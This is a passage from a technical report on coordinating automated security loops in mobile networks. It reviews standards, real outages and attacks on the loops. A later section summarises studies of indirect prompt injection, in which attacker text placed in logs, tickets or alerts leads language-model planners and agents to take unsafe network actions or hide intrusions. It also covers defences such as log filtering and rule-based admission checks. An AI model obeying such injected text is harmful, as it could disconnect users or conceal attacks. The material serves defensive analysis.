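A coordinator can still be overwhelmed by the hundreds or thousands of loops that ETSI expects networks to run. ETSI proposes grouping loops with related goals so that each group looks like a single loop from outside. Within a group, only one loop at a time may pass its decision on for execution. This prevents contradictory orders, but a security loop might have to wait its turn during an attack unless it could pause the others.

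3GPP also deals with unpredicted effects. A loop's change to one cell might affect five neighbouring cells when only three were predicted. Under TS 28.567, a loop can notify other loops of an action and how long its effects should take to appear, which may be seconds for load balancing or minutes for a change to handovers. The other loops then rate the effect on a scale such as 0 to 10, and the first loop can undo the action or avoid it in future.

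These grades suit gradual tuning better than containment. They arrive after the harm, and even a correct isolation would probably get low grades from every performance loop it affected. A coordinator that simply averaged the grades could reverse a response that was working.

Escalation also depends on a score. The operator sets a confidence threshold, and a loop refers any decision that scores below it to another loop or to the coordinator. 3GPP lets whoever builds the loop decide how to calculate confidence. Many detectors' scores are poorly calibrated, so an 8 from one supplier's loop could be less trustworthy than a 6 from another's.

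The coordinator may also exempt a loop from coordination if its large changes have consistently had good results. This would be risky for a security loop, which could be exempted after stopping hundreds of simple flooding attacks and then respond without coordination to a kind of attack it had never encountered.

The specification is new, and its main examples are repairing faults and restoring performance, not responding to attacks. It doesn't define the exact information that loops should exchange to resolve an action conflict, or how to decide whether a drop in performance is serious enough to act on. Nokia proposed corrections in 3GPP's *Rel-19 CR TS28.567 Small corrections* (2025), a month after ETSI published the text. For Release 20, 3GPP's *CCL* (2025), a set of slides for a joint meeting with the ZSM group, proposes a study of conflicts between different kinds of management software.

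### What has been shown to work

The security projects have demonstrated much less than the standards describe:

| Part of coordination | In the standards | In the security projects |
|---|---|---|
| Passing an alert up and an order down | ETSI and 3GPP define escalation, and ETSI defines delegation | The vehicle testbed did this between two sites |
| Comparing plans before execution | ETSI defines a service that reports conflicts | INSPIRE-5Gplus built a detector for security policies only |
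| Settling conflicts between security and performance loops | 3GPP defines types of conflict and a coordinator, but leaves many decision rules open | No reported test |
| Undoing an action that harmed another domain | 3GPP lets an authorised user request it | No reported test |

The evidence is limited even where the projects built something. Chollon and colleagues don't report how many conflicts their detector finds or misses, and they left testing the whole framework across several domains to future work. Later trials ran responses across domains, but they measured how quickly a security loop worked when nothing else was competing with it, whereas a working operator's network would have many other loops running at the same time.

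### Domains owned by different companies

Coordination is harder when different companies control the domains. In the example, the edge site could belong to a cloud provider and its links to a separate transport company. ETSI appears to have set this case aside while drafting its 2021 specification, whose change history lists a 2020 contribution that removed interactions between loops at different operators.

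The companies would see little of each other's networks. ETSI makes it optional for a domain to offer its coordination services to outsiders, so a company can keep its loops' plans and status private. It may want to, since a response plan can reveal its customers or the weaknesses in its defences. But a coordinator with access only to the mobile operator's plan has no other plan to compare it with. If the cloud provider isolates the edge site, the operator may find out only when connections start to fail.

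Their capabilities may not match either. The operator might want to filter one server's traffic, while the cloud provider's interface only allows the operator to shut the server down. Priorities could also be misleading, because each company assigns them when it designs its loops, and one company's "high" might be another's "medium".

Reversing a mistake is the most difficult problem. Within one company, a manager or an end-to-end loop can order a domain to reopen the site, but an operator can only ask another provider to do so, and its customers remain cut off while the provider's staff decide whether the request is genuine and safe. 3GPP lets authorised users request that a loop revoke an action, but this doesn't solve the problem because the provider chooses whom to authorise.

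Before an attack, the companies could settle some of this by contract, including which actions each may request, how quickly the other must answer and when a block expires. An expiry time is especially useful because the block ends unless the company that imposed it renews it, so neither company needs authority over the other. But a correct block also ends if the renewal comes too late, and the attack can then resume.

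## What happens when a network wrongly cuts off its own users

Research prototypes provide little evidence of the harm a mistaken disconnection can cause, because nobody depends on them to call an ambulance or run a train. Outages in working networks are better evidence. In some of them, automatic protection cut off millions of people to contain a fault in a small part of the network. Most of these outages began with routine maintenance, not an attack. The protection followed fixed rules, and none of the outages involved an AI-driven security loop acting across domains.

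### Protection that disconnected everyone

At 2:42 a.m. on 22 February 2024, an employee of the US operator AT&T Mobility added a misconfigured piece of equipment to the network. AT&T's procedures required a colleague to review the configuration first, but nobody had. The US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), describes what followed in its *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024). Other equipment passed the error on, which triggered an automatic response called Protection Mode. This disconnected the systems that process calls and 5G data from the radio masts. By 2:45, customers in all 50 states had lost voice and 5G data services. The outage affected more than 125 million devices and blocked more than 92 million calls.

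The fault was real, and AT&T had set up Protection Mode to stop such faults from spreading. The FCC doesn't estimate how much damage the fault would have done without Protection Mode, but it concludes that the outage would not have happened if the next piece of equipment in the chain had had suitable controls. Those controls could have contained the fault without disconnecting users across the country.

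Optus, Australia's second-largest operator, had a similar failure on 8 November 2023. A software upgrade at an internet exchange run by its parent company, Singtel, moved traffic to a different link. A large batch of routing information, which routers use to choose paths for traffic, then spread through the Optus network. It exceeded a preset limit on about 90 routers, which disconnected from the core. *The Optus network outage*, a chapter of an Australian Senate committee report, estimates that 10.2 million subscribers lost service.

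The limits were default settings, according to Optus's submission, quoted in iTnews' *Optus outage blamed on edge router default settings*. Its chief executive told the senators that her team hadn't known about the failsafe. One router disconnecting would probably have done little harm, because Optus had spare equipment and alternative paths. But all the backups depended on the same group of routers, according to iTnews' *Optus had not contemplated an outage as big as November 8*.

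Local security loops could all fail in the same way at once. If an operator copies one traffic threshold to every base station, a surge on New Year's Eve could set off thousands of loops within minutes. Each would restrict only its own small area, so no single action would look excessive, and the operator could detect the problem only by counting restrictions across the whole network.

### A network without a limit

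Removing automatic limits can also cut off users. On 8 July 2022, staff at the Canadian operator Rogers were tidying up router settings when they deleted a filter that held back routing information. The resulting flood used up the memory and processing power of the core routers, which crashed within minutes. More than 12 million home, mobile and business customers lost service. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), written for Canada's telecoms regulator, concludes that an overload limit on the core routers could have prevented the failure.

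Routers at both Optus and Rogers received too much routing information. Optus's routers disconnected, Rogers's crashed, and customers of both networks lost service. The important design choice is therefore how a router responds when it reaches its limit. Much of the traffic can continue if the router rejects the excess and keeps using its existing routes, whereas disconnecting protects the router but cuts off its users. Optus later changed its gateway settings to stop large routing changes from spreading, according to Parliament of Australia's *Optus' response to the network outage*.

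An automated risk rating also made Rogers' mistake more likely. The deletion was part of the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade that the company had rated as high-risk. After the earlier phases went well, an algorithm lowered the rating to "Low", so staff no longer needed laboratory tests or senior approval. But success with the earlier changes was poor evidence that a different change was safe, and 3GPP's exemption for loops with good records carries the same risk.

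### A defence that amplified an attack

The case closest to a security loop began on 30 July 2024, when a denial-of-service attack on Microsoft's Azure cloud activated the company's automatic defences. The Stack quotes Microsoft's initial finding that an error in those defences "amplified the impact of the attack rather than mitigating it". Some customers had trouble connecting for almost eight hours. *DDoS cyberattack affects several Microsoft services*, a summary by Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, says the incident affected Azure Front Door and Azure's content delivery network, which carry traffic to websites and applications. Customers also had problems with parts of Microsoft 365 and with the portal they use to manage their Azure systems. The published accounts mention no effect on emergency calls.

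The alert in this case was correct, and the harm came from how the defences carried out the response, so a detector with fewer false alarms would not have helped. Microsoft's early statements didn't identify the error, so they don't show whether testing could have caught it.

### Why recovery took hours

The failures took minutes, but the repairs took most of a day, and the delays had different causes:

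| Outage | First part of the recovery | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T, 2024 | Almost 2 hours to remove the faulty equipment | More than 10 hours to clear the congestion and other registration problems |
| Optus, 2023 | About 6½ hours before staff began to reboot the network | About 5½ hours to restore 99% of customers |
| Rogers, 2022 | About 14 hours to find the cause | About 12 hours to restore service gradually |
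| Azure, 2024 | About 2½ hours to relieve most of the disruption | About 5½ hours to restore the remaining customers |

Rogers took so long to find the cause because the outage had also cut off its engineers. They normally controlled distant equipment through a management network that ran over the failed core. The operations centre had no backup connection from another company. Staff also relied on Rogers phones, so the company had to send them SIM cards from its competitors, and engineers had to travel to the affected routers. At first they had no error logs, and they had made several changes that night, so they didn't know which one to undo. A little over an hour into the outage, Rogers' technology chief warned two competitors about possible cyberattacks. An automated loop that mistook the outage for an attack might have isolated still more equipment.

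At Optus, staff had to reboot about 100 devices at 14 locations by hand. The chief executive told senators that the outage had also made it harder for employees to communicate with each other. A security loop that isolated a site could cut off the site's engineers in the same way. Rogers has since built a separate management network and given its response teams backup connections.

Microsoft's delay had another cause. Its first network changes may have had side effects, according to Urgent Communications' *Microsoft: Azure DDoS attack amplified by cyber-defense error*. The company tried a revised fix in Asia-Pacific and Europe before using it in the Americas. CPO Magazine reports that most of the disruption ended within two and a half hours, so customers in the last group waited much longer than the rest. However, releasing the fix in stages made a second mistake less likely to affect every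 region.

AT&T removed the faulty equipment fairly quickly, but then millions of devices tried to register with the network at once, sending far more requests than its systems could handle. Engineers shut off access to some congested systems and rebooted others, and registrations didn't return to normal until 12:30 p.m. As a precaution, Rogers limited how fast phones could register while it restored service.

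A loop like MonB5G's could misclassify this rush as a signalling flood and ban devices for trying to reconnect, so an operator would need to adjust or suspend the loop before restoring service.

The registration queue also explains why scope can matter more than speed. Suppose an automatic response disconnects N devices for D hours, and the core can then register μ devices an hour. The average device waits another N/(2μ) hours, so the total loss of service in device-hours is:

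H = N·D + N²/(2μ)

The second term grows with the square of the number of devices. Take 125 million devices, a disconnection of two hours and an assumed capacity of 18 million registrations an hour:

| Response | Lost device-hours |
|---|---|
| Disconnect all devices for two hours | 684 million |
| Disconnect all devices for one hour | 559 million |
| Disconnect half the devices for two hours | 234 million |

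Reversing the mistake twice as fast reduces the loss by 18%, while disconnecting half as many devices reduces it by 66%. The capacity figure is illustrative, and the model assumes each device registers successfully at its first attempt. Repeated attempts would make a large disconnection worse. For a few hundred devices the queue is negligible, so halving the time or the number of devices has about the same effect.

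### Two later outages in Australia

The two most relevant outages of 2025 and 2026 involved weaknesses that a security loop could share, although automatic protection started neither of them. On 18 September 2025, Optus and its contractor Nokia were upgrading a firewall using a procedure that shut down equipment without first redirecting its calls. Ordinary calls went through by another route, but emergency calls failed for almost 14 hours, according to RNZ (2025). Closing an edge site's links before redirecting its traffic would be the same mistake in a containment plan.

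Monitoring that looked only at total call volume could easily have missed the failure, because most calls still worked. According to Information Age, Optus's chief executive told a Senate committee that staff had not acted on alarms. Human review didn't prevent the mistake either. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025) lists ten engineering errors identified by the independent investigation, including one by three Nokia engineers who had reviewed the chosen procedure. Of 605 people who tried to call the emergency number, about three-quarters couldn't get through. RNZ reports two deaths, while an earlier government statement, DITRDCSA's *Opening Statement*, gives three.

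Telstra, another Australian operator, had a nationwide outage on 8 July 2026 after planned work on the system that synchronises its equipment's clocks. A GPS card reset and began sending a date in 2006, according to Michael West Media's *Audit identifies cause of Telstra's nationwide outage* (2026). The supplier had issued a software update that would have prevented this. Telstra had three time servers, in Sydney, Melbourne and Perth, but the wrong date still spread through parts of the mobile network (Hochstein, *Thoughts on the July 8th Telestra outage report*, 2026). At the peak, the fault affected about 45% of calls and data sessions, according to Telstra's *Our mobile network outage has been resolved*.

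A loop that works across domains also needs accurate clocks, because it compares the times of events in different places. One wrong date could therefore mislead several detectors that otherwise work independently. It could also defeat the time limit on a block. If a ten-minute block is set to expire at a particular date and time, and the clock then jumps back to 2006, the block could last for 20 years. A timer that counts elapsed minutes would avoid this.

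### Emergency calls in a partly working network

When a phone's own network fails, the phone can often make emergency calls through a competitor's network. But masts can keep transmitting after the network's core has failed, so the phone may stay connected to a mast that can't carry its call.

During the AT&T outage, more than 25,000 emergency calls failed. Some phones had switched to SOS mode, which allows only emergency calls, but these calls got through only if the phone connected to another operator's mast. AT&T's 4G equipment still broadcast public emergency alerts, so some customers could receive a warning but not call for help.

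Optus's 4G and 5G masts switched off automatically, but some 3G equipment stayed on. Optus thinks this stopped some nearby phones from looking for another network. *Optus pays $12 million penalty for Triple Zero outage* (2024), from Australia's communications regulator, ACMA, found that 2,145 people couldn't reach the emergency service. Optus also failed to check on 369 people who had tried to call. Rogers's masts also stayed on without a working core, and only some newer phones switched to another network by themselves. The number of failed calls is withheld from the public version of the Xona report.

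Since 1 November 2025, Australia has had stricter rules on "wilting", which means switching off masts during an outage so that phones look for another network. A complete shutdown can therefore be safer for an emergency caller than a partial one.

The vehicle testbed's radio ban carries a similar risk on a much smaller scale. If the car's emergency call system used the same connection, a wrongly banned car could be stuck in a cell that rejects all its calls. The ban would need an exception for emergency calls or a way to let the car switch to another network.

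Failed emergency calls are also hard to count afterwards. Optus first told the Senate about 228, because somebody had searched the records with the wrong setting, and later raised the number to at least 2,697. A security loop that assesses its own actions from network records could miss the same harm.

### Hospitals, vehicles and shared equipment

Wrongful disconnection also harms people who aren't customers of the operator, and the harm can continue after the connection returns. The Optus outage disrupted phone services at one private company's 70 hospitals and clinics. It also affected the Royal Adelaide Hospital, so the hospital in Broken Hill, a remote mining town, couldn't refer patients to its usual retrieval centre. In Melbourne, train drivers lost contact with their control room, so the train operator stopped services for an hour and cancelled hundreds of trains during the day.

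Customers who pay for a separate service can be affected too. AT&T runs FirstNet, a network for US police, fire and ambulance services, under a contract that requires 99.99% availability, or no more than about 53 minutes of downtime a year. The 2024 outage lasted about three hours for FirstNet. The body that oversees FirstNet had told Congress that its core was separate from that of AT&T's commercial network, but an error in expanding AT&T's network disconnected both. In *February 2024 FirstNet Authority's Nationwide Public Safety Broadband Network Outage* (2024), auditors at the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General questioned whether the two cores were fully separate.

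A hospital with its own slice faces a similar risk if a response shuts down a core function that the hospital shares with the infected cameras. It can't plan for this unless the operator tells it what the slices share.

The damage also depends on whether users can afford a backup. The Commerce Department OIG interviewed ten public safety agencies. One sheriff's department had fitted its patrol vehicles with equipment that automatically switched to another operator. A police department without such a backup had to use landlines and officers' own phones, and said a second subscription would be hard to afford. An ambulance service that uses FirstNet to send heart readings to hospitals happened to have no patient who needed this during the outage. Nine of the ten agencies said neither AT&T nor FirstNet had told them about the outage, though FirstNet's overseers pointed out that the sample is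 small. Warnings matter because an agency may not switch to its backup until it knows the main service has failed.

The operator pays for only part of this harm. Optus calculated that a refund for the lost day would be worth A$1 to A$2 per customer, and offered extra data instead. The penalty of just over A$12 million came to about A$1.20 per affected subscriber. Neither amount reflects a shop's lost sales or an unanswered emergency call. An operator that judged the harm of a mistaken response by its own refunds and fines would far underestimate it, and its automated loop would disconnect people on weaker evidence than it should.

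## How an attacker can mislead the loop

Most of the outages in the previous section began with a mistake, but an attacker could try to cause similar damage on purpose. If a false report can make a closed loop cut off a hospital, the attacker doesn't need thousands of infected cameras. Automation therefore gives attackers a new target, because anyone who controls what a loop measures, or the goal it works towards, may be able to make it disrupt the network it is meant to protect.

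ETSI's *Zero-touch network and Service Management (ZSM); Closed-Loop Automation Security aspects* (2026) lists such threats for each stage of a loop and for loops that work together. It is a study, so the remedies it proposes are not mandatory.

### A false fault report

The study's most detailed example comes from *ZSM Security*, by Benzaïd and Taleb (2020). In normal operation, a loop receives a report that a network function has stopped responding, diagnoses a failed link and reroutes the traffic. An attacker then sends the same report about a function that is working normally. This time the loop may diagnose an overload and add computing capacity or start more copies of the function. If the false reports continue, the loop could use up the capacity that other services need, causing a denial of service.

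Benzaïd and Taleb also describe a version in which the loop responds by rerouting the traffic. An attacker who can interfere with that change could send the traffic through a switch they control and read it.

After the false report arrives, every stage of the loop works as designed. The logs would show a fault followed by a quick repair, so an engineer who reviewed them might find nothing wrong.

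Operators already automate the tasks in this example. *Operator-Controlled 6G* (Soldani, 2026) says that closed loops handle fault detection, traffic steering and capacity management at Rakuten Mobile, the Japanese operator where Soldani works. He wants AI agents to run future networks "without per-action human approval".

### Threats at each stage

An attacker can interfere at any stage of a loop. The effects below come from applying ETSI's threats to the example of the infected cameras and the hospital's booking server.

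| Stage | What an attacker could alter | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Measurements or logs | The loop misses the flood, or responds to one that isn't happening |
| Analysis | The conditions that trigger an alert, or the results | The loop raises no alert, or identifies the clinics as the source |
| Decision | Training data, or the test results for a model | A retrained model classifies the flood as normal, or the loop replaces a good model with a worse one |
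| Execution | The inventory of available equipment | The loop sends its filter to the wrong switch, or relies on a firewall that doesn't exist |
| All stages | The loop's goal | The loop protects the cameras' traffic at the hospital's expense |

For most of these threats, ETSI recommends integrity protection and strict access control. With integrity protection, the sender attaches a code calculated from the message and a secret key. If someone changes the message in transit, the code no longer matches and the receiver can reject it. Access control limits who can write to the logs, the inventory or the goal. Both techniques are well established and should stop an outsider from altering data between the sensor and the loop.

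An attacker can also steal information that makes a later attack easier, such as a map of the network, a list of its known problems or a copy of the detection model. ETSI's remedies for theft include encryption and access control.

Benzaïd and Taleb tested how well an attacker with full knowledge of a flood detector could mislead it. The detector classified 99.65% of test records correctly. When they altered the records, accuracy fell by between 58% and 87%, depending on the method. Training the detector on altered examples made it much more robust. The test probably overstates the danger, because the researchers changed numbers in a dataset directly. Someone sending real traffic can't set every measurement independently and still carry out the attack.

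Integrity protection is less effective against poisoned training data. It prevents an attacker from changing stored records, but hijacked devices can create misleading records just by using the network. An attacker could slowly increase traffic to mislead a detector that retrains itself, even though every record would be genuine.

ETSI's *Zero-touch network and Service Management (ZSM); ZSM security aspects* (2024), a full specification, describes a better response, in which a service copies a model into an isolated test environment and simulates poisoning and other attacks on it. If the model performs badly, another service can retrain or harden it. However, every capability ETSI lists for these services is optional. An operator could also test every retrained model on a fixed set of known attacks before using it. This would reveal whether the model had stopped recognising those attacks,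 but not whether it had learned to ignore a new kind.

Altering a goal can be the simplest attack. In an example that ETSI also takes from Benzaïd and Taleb, an operator's intent sets a "high" security level for web traffic from a slice. The system translates this into a firewall, deep packet inspection and an intrusion prevention system. If an attacker changes "high" to "low", the system installs only the firewall. The loop would meet the altered goal but leave the slice exposed. The 2024 specification requires ETSI's architecture to support automatic detection of forged intents, but doesn't include a method for detecting them.

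### When loops trust each other

Cooperation between domains gives an attacker more messages to forge. Someone who impersonates an upper loop could ask the lower loops for their action plans and learn how the network will respond. Someone who alters the plans in transit could create a conflict or hide one from the coordinator. An attacker could also give a loop the wrong location for the equipment it manages, so that the loop applies a correct action to the wrong target.

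Attackers can also exploit a loop's safety controls. For example, ETSI warns that an attacker could forge or alter the command that pauses or resumes a loop. A forged pause could halt containment during an attack, and a forged resume could restart a loop that an engineer had stopped because it was causing harm. An operator therefore needs to protect these commands at least as well as the commands that change the network.

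Uneven protection across domains is another weakness. A remote edge site may lack the computing power for a firewall or protection against traffic floods, yet a central loop may depend on its reports. An attacker who can't break into the well-protected core could take over the edge site and send the loop false data from there.

Domains that share knowledge can then spread the error. ETSI expects domains to exchange configurations and operating history to improve each other's decisions, and INSPIRE-5Gplus can copy a countermeasure from one domain to the rest. If the original finding was false, a wrongful block at one edge site could be repeated across every domain. Peer loops are particularly hard to protect because no upper loop has to approve what they exchange.

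### Trust scores for loops

One of ETSI's three proposals for these problems is to give each loop a trust score that changes with its behaviour. When an upper loop detects a possible breach of a service agreement, it calls a component named the Trust Engine to assess the loops below. The engine collects evidence such as performance figures, security logs and known software vulnerabilities, calculates the scores and signs a record of the result.

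ETSI illustrates this with two loops:

| | Loop 1 | Loop 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Three anomaly alerts in 24 hours, delays of 200 milliseconds, a known software vulnerability | 95% uptime, no recorded breaches, delays of 50 milliseconds |
| Trust score | 40 out of 100 | 90 out of 100 |
| Response | The upper loop isolates it | The upper loop lets it route traffic |

After an update removes the vulnerability, loop 1 can ask for a new assessment.

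The vulnerability is a good reason for caution, because the operator can confirm it independently. The rest of the evidence is weaker, because a compromised loop that suppresses its alerts would look like loop 2, and a sound loop that reports attacks would look like loop 1. An attacker could exploit the scores by provoking alerts and delays in a sound loop, so that the upper loop isolates it and moves its work to a loop the attacker already controls. The example also treats 95% uptime as a sign of reliability, although that allows 36 hours of downtime in a 30-day month.

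A signed record of the score prevents anyone from denying it later, but the evidence behind the score could still be false. ETSI leaves the details of the evaluation to future standards. It also lists as future work a way to explain why the system judged a loop untrustworthy. Without that explanation, an engineer would struggle to tell a compromised loop from one that an attacker had made to look compromised.

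### Access control and exposure

ETSI's second proposal is access control designed for loops. Each loop would have to authenticate before cooperating with another. It would receive only the permissions needed for a task and lose them when the task ended. The system would record every request and could quarantine any loop user whose behaviour failed an audit.

This is the strongest of the three proposals, because it limits the damage even if an attacker takes over a genuine loop. A hijacked loop that only has permission to filter traffic from one edge site can't disconnect a whole city. The limit is less useful when a loop needs powerful permissions to do its job. For example, the vehicle testbed's end-to-end loop has to be able to ban cars, so an attacker who controlled it could ban them too.

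The third proposal would control which services and data a loop exposes to other loops. The system would decide in real time, based on the requesting loop's trust score, its role and the current situation. In ETSI's example, a loop can see a domain's equipment inventory only if the loop's trust score is above 80 and nobody has declared a security incident.

That rule would hide useful information from an attacker, but could also withhold it from the defence when it is most needed. A containment loop needs data on what equipment is available during an incident. An attacker could therefore stop the loops from sharing data by causing a small incident, and then begin a larger attack. ETSI recognises that exposing too little information can make automation fail, and notes that a loop may need to expose more during a serious incident.

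The approval procedure also needs work. As ETSI describes it, the cross-domain system can approve a request by itself. The domain that holds the data evaluates the request only if that first check doesn't pass, so a domain with stricter rules might never get to apply them.

### What ETSI already requires

The 2024 ETSI specification covers some of the same issues. It makes authentication, authorisation, security logs and audits mandatory across domains, but services that assess trustworthiness, or that check a supplier's software and monitor it in use, are optional. An operator can therefore comply by confirming the identity of a loop in another domain, without assessing whether its data are reliable.

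One of the optional trust services is remote attestation, in which a computer provides evidence of the software it is running. This could reveal that an intruder had replaced a loop's program with a modified copy, but not that the original program was working from false measurements.

ETSI also requires its architecture to support automatic detection of, and reaction to, security incidents in the loops themselves. This is sensible because a compromised loop can do harm quickly. But the monitoring software also relies on measurements and logs, so an attacker may be able to mislead both it and the loop. The protection is stronger if the monitoring software gets its data by a separate route.

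### Misleading text in logs

An attacker may be able to influence a language-model planner without breaking into anything, because logs contain web addresses, user names and other text that the sender chooses. A model that reads a log also reads any text the attacker put there, and may follow it as an instruction. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The risk also applies to planners such as SecLoop and MobiLLM, because they depend on logs or alerts.

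*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test to network management. It gave three small language models ordinary network tasks, along with tickets, alerts or logs that contained misleading text. The models could choose from six simulated tools, one of which changed the network's configuration. Without a defence, the models chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of 240 attack cases.

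Warning the models not to trust the text reduced the rate to between 18% and 26%, depending on the wording and layout of the warning. A second check, in which the same model judged the proposed action without seeing the misleading text, reduced it to 10% on average, but the rate was 0% for one model and almost 29% for another. An operator would therefore have to test its own model before relying on either defence. Only a separate program that checked each change against a trusted approval record prevented every unsafe action, but Shayoni and colleagues assume that the attacker can't alter that record.

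Misleading text can also hide an attack. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, asked GPT-4o mini, an older small model, to classify, summarise or recommend a response to synthetic security logs. On average, the attacks succeeded 26.6% of the time without a defence and 11.8% with the strongest one. These averages include kinds of attack that rarely or never worked, and a real attacker would choose a better one. The most effective attack on summaries succeeded 96% of the time without a defence and 38% with the strongest. Even with the strongest defence, one kind of attack on recommendations succeeded 20% of the time, making the model advise against acting on a real attack.

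The effect of such rates depends on the attacker's goal. To hide an intrusion that leaves ten separate records, the attacker has to succeed with all ten. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance, the chance of hiding them all would be about one in ten million. Provoking a harmful action takes only one success, so ten independent attempts at 10% each would give a 65% chance. Real attempts aren't fully independent, since a model that rejects a message once may reject it every time. Even so, a defence that looks adequate for an assistant that only sorts alerts may be far too weak for a loop that can disconnect users.

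Results from cloud computing also vary by model. In *LogJack* (2026), a test of agents that diagnose faults from cloud logs, explicit instructions not to execute commands reduced successful attacks to almost zero for most models, but Llama 3.3 70B still carried out the attacker's commands in 30% of trials.

A more dependable defence is to keep the attacker's text away from the model. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues showed that false clues in monitoring data could lead AI agents to damage the systems they manage, even when the attacker had no prior knowledge of the target. They also built a filter that cleans the data before the agent reads them. It reliably blocked the attacks without affecting the agent's normal work, because monitoring data have a regular structure and contain little text that users need to write.

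*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) recommends a similar separation for cloud logs, keeping fields that the cloud provider generates, such as the time of a request, apart from fields that the client supplies. The software that links events uses only the provider's fields, and the model receives the client's text shortened and clearly marked. A mobile operator could do the same with its own logs, but it would lose some evidence, since an attacker's text can help identify the attack.

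Good records help when these defences fail. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that splits fault diagnosis into four logged stages, so engineers can find the stage that went wrong, correct it and rerun the diagnosis from there. This is more useful for preventing a repeat of the mistake than for undoing it, because users may already have lost their connections.

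### Genuine reports of false events

Authentication shows who sent a message and integrity protection shows that nobody changed it on the way, but neither shows that the message is true. Benzaïd and Taleb point out that a compromised network function can supply false monitoring data. The function would send that data with valid credentials. An attacker can also mislead the loop through a sound sensor by staging the event it measures. Likewise, an authentic log can accurately record text that an attacker supplied.

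Evidence from a second source helps only if the attacker can't influence both sources. The 88% precision of two independent detectors in the example city holds only if false alarms are accidental. If an attacker could make another 1,000 legitimate vehicles trigger both detectors, precision would fall to about 9%, and a loop that acted whenever both detectors agreed would ban all 1,000. An operator choosing a second source should therefore consider both how often it is wrong by accident and what an attacker would have to break into to falsify it.

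Sometimes the loop can test a report directly. In the false-fault example, it could send a request over a separate connection to the function that has supposedly stopped responding. A prompt answer would be good evidence that the report was false, and the test might take less than a second. Claims about intentions are much harder to test. A sensor that has just registered, for instance, would answer a request the same way whether it was hijacked or recovering from a power cut. For alerts like these, an operator has to assume that an attacker will sometimes mislead the planner, and needs limits on the planner's actions that hold even then.

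## Checks between the decision and the action

A planner that an attacker can mislead shouldn't be able to change the network directly. An admission check separates the planner from the network. The planner proposes an action, and a small program with fixed rules decides whether it goes ahead. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of AI agents in network operations, calls this boundary a "verification wall" that no proposed change may bypass.

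The program only has to recognise unacceptable actions, not diagnose the attack, so engineers can keep it simple enough to test thoroughly, however complicated the planner becomes.

### The Oulu prototype

A team led from the University of Oulu in Finland built a check of this kind for the edge of a 5G network. In their design, Ahmad, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomy in Check*, treat every planner as untrusted, whether it follows rules or uses a language model. The planner can't write settings for the equipment. It can only submit one of six requests, each with a fixed impact score:

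| Request | Impact |
|---|---|
| Monitor traffic | 0 |
| Ask a person for approval | 0 |
| Return to the last approved state | 1 |
| Rate-limit traffic | 2 |
| Send traffic for closer inspection | 3 |
| Isolate non-critical devices or traffic | 4 |

A program called the governor then applies five tests, and the request must pass them all:

1. The request is valid. It must be on the list, with settings in the permitted range.
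2. It doesn't restrict protected traffic, such as patient alarms in a hospital ward, unless the policy contains an explicit exemption.
3. It leaves spare capacity for protected traffic. The prototype reserves twice the bandwidth that the alarms normally use.
4. Enough time has passed since the last approved change to the same target. The minimum is half a second, which stops an attacker from making the system switch rapidly between settings.
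5. Its impact is in proportion to the evidence.

If the request passes, the governor signs a record of its decision. A separate program checks the signature and selects from settings that engineers installed in advance, so the planner can't introduce a new kind of action. If the request fails, the governor returns the reason and sometimes suggests a milder action.

Two of these tests have awkward side effects. An attacker who hijacks a patient monitor gains the protection meant for its alarms, and the planner can then only ask a person for approval. The time limit, as Ahmad and colleagues define it, also applies to a request to undo the previous action. This hardly matters when the limit is half a second, but an operator that chose ten minutes would have to wait that long to undo a mistake.

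### Impact in proportion to evidence

The fifth test compares the impact score with a limit:

φ = max(1, 4s·c(u))

Here s is the severity of the apparent attack, which the prototype estimates from dropped packets and full queues. The uncertainty u runs from 0 to 1 and rises when measurements are old or sources disagree. The factor c(u) is 1 up to u = 0.5, then falls linearly to 0 at u = 1.

| Severity | Uncertainty | Limit | Rate-limiting (2) | Isolation (4) |
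|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.2 | Passes | Fails |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.6 | Fails | Fails |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 | Passes | Passes |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 3.2 | Passes | Fails |

The limit never falls below 1, so the planner can always monitor, ask for approval or propose a return to an earlier state. If severity can't exceed 1, isolation passes the check only when severity is at its maximum and uncertainty is at most 0.5.

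This strictness protects innocent users from harsh action on poor evidence, but it may also let an attacker who stops a few sensors from reporting prevent isolation, the strongest response. When the researchers withheld reports from some devices, uncertainty rose to 0.6, a level at which the governor would block isolation however severe the attack became.

The governor could also allow action when there is no attack, because neither severity nor uncertainty measures the probability of an attack. When many devices reconnect at once after a blackout, severity could be 1 and uncertainty 0.2, and the governor would allow the planner to isolate ordinary devices. An operator could reduce this risk by replacing severity with the probability of an attack, corrected for how rare attacks are.

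### What the prototype showed

The test used only three devices, which sent alarms and routine data over Wi-Fi to a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. The Pi enforced the governor's decisions and connected to the core through the university's 5G test network.

In a run with no attack, the language model made 473 decisions. Most were ordinary text, which the system ignored, and 51 were structured requests. The governor rejected 38 of these requests because 19 were invalid, 5 would have restricted protected traffic, and 14 were out of proportion to the evidence.

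Half the rejected requests contained basic errors, such as a rate limit of zero, that any input check would catch. The other 19 are better evidence that the governor is useful, because those requests were valid but could have delayed an alarm or restricted traffic without good reason. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and today's models would probably make fewer such mistakes. The results don't show whether the 13 approved requests were useful.

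In every test, 99% of the check's decisions took less than 0.13 milliseconds, which is negligible in a response that takes seconds.

The governor's benefit to the protected traffic is less clear. In normal operation, the alarms arrived about as regularly without it as with it. They were due every 100 milliseconds, and with the rule-based planner, 99% of the gaps between them ran over by no more than 7.0 milliseconds without the governor and 7.3 with it. The governor did no measurable harm, but it also had little to prevent. During the simulated attacks, Ahmad and colleagues counted the requests it rejected but didn't measure how late the alarms would have been if those requests had gone through.

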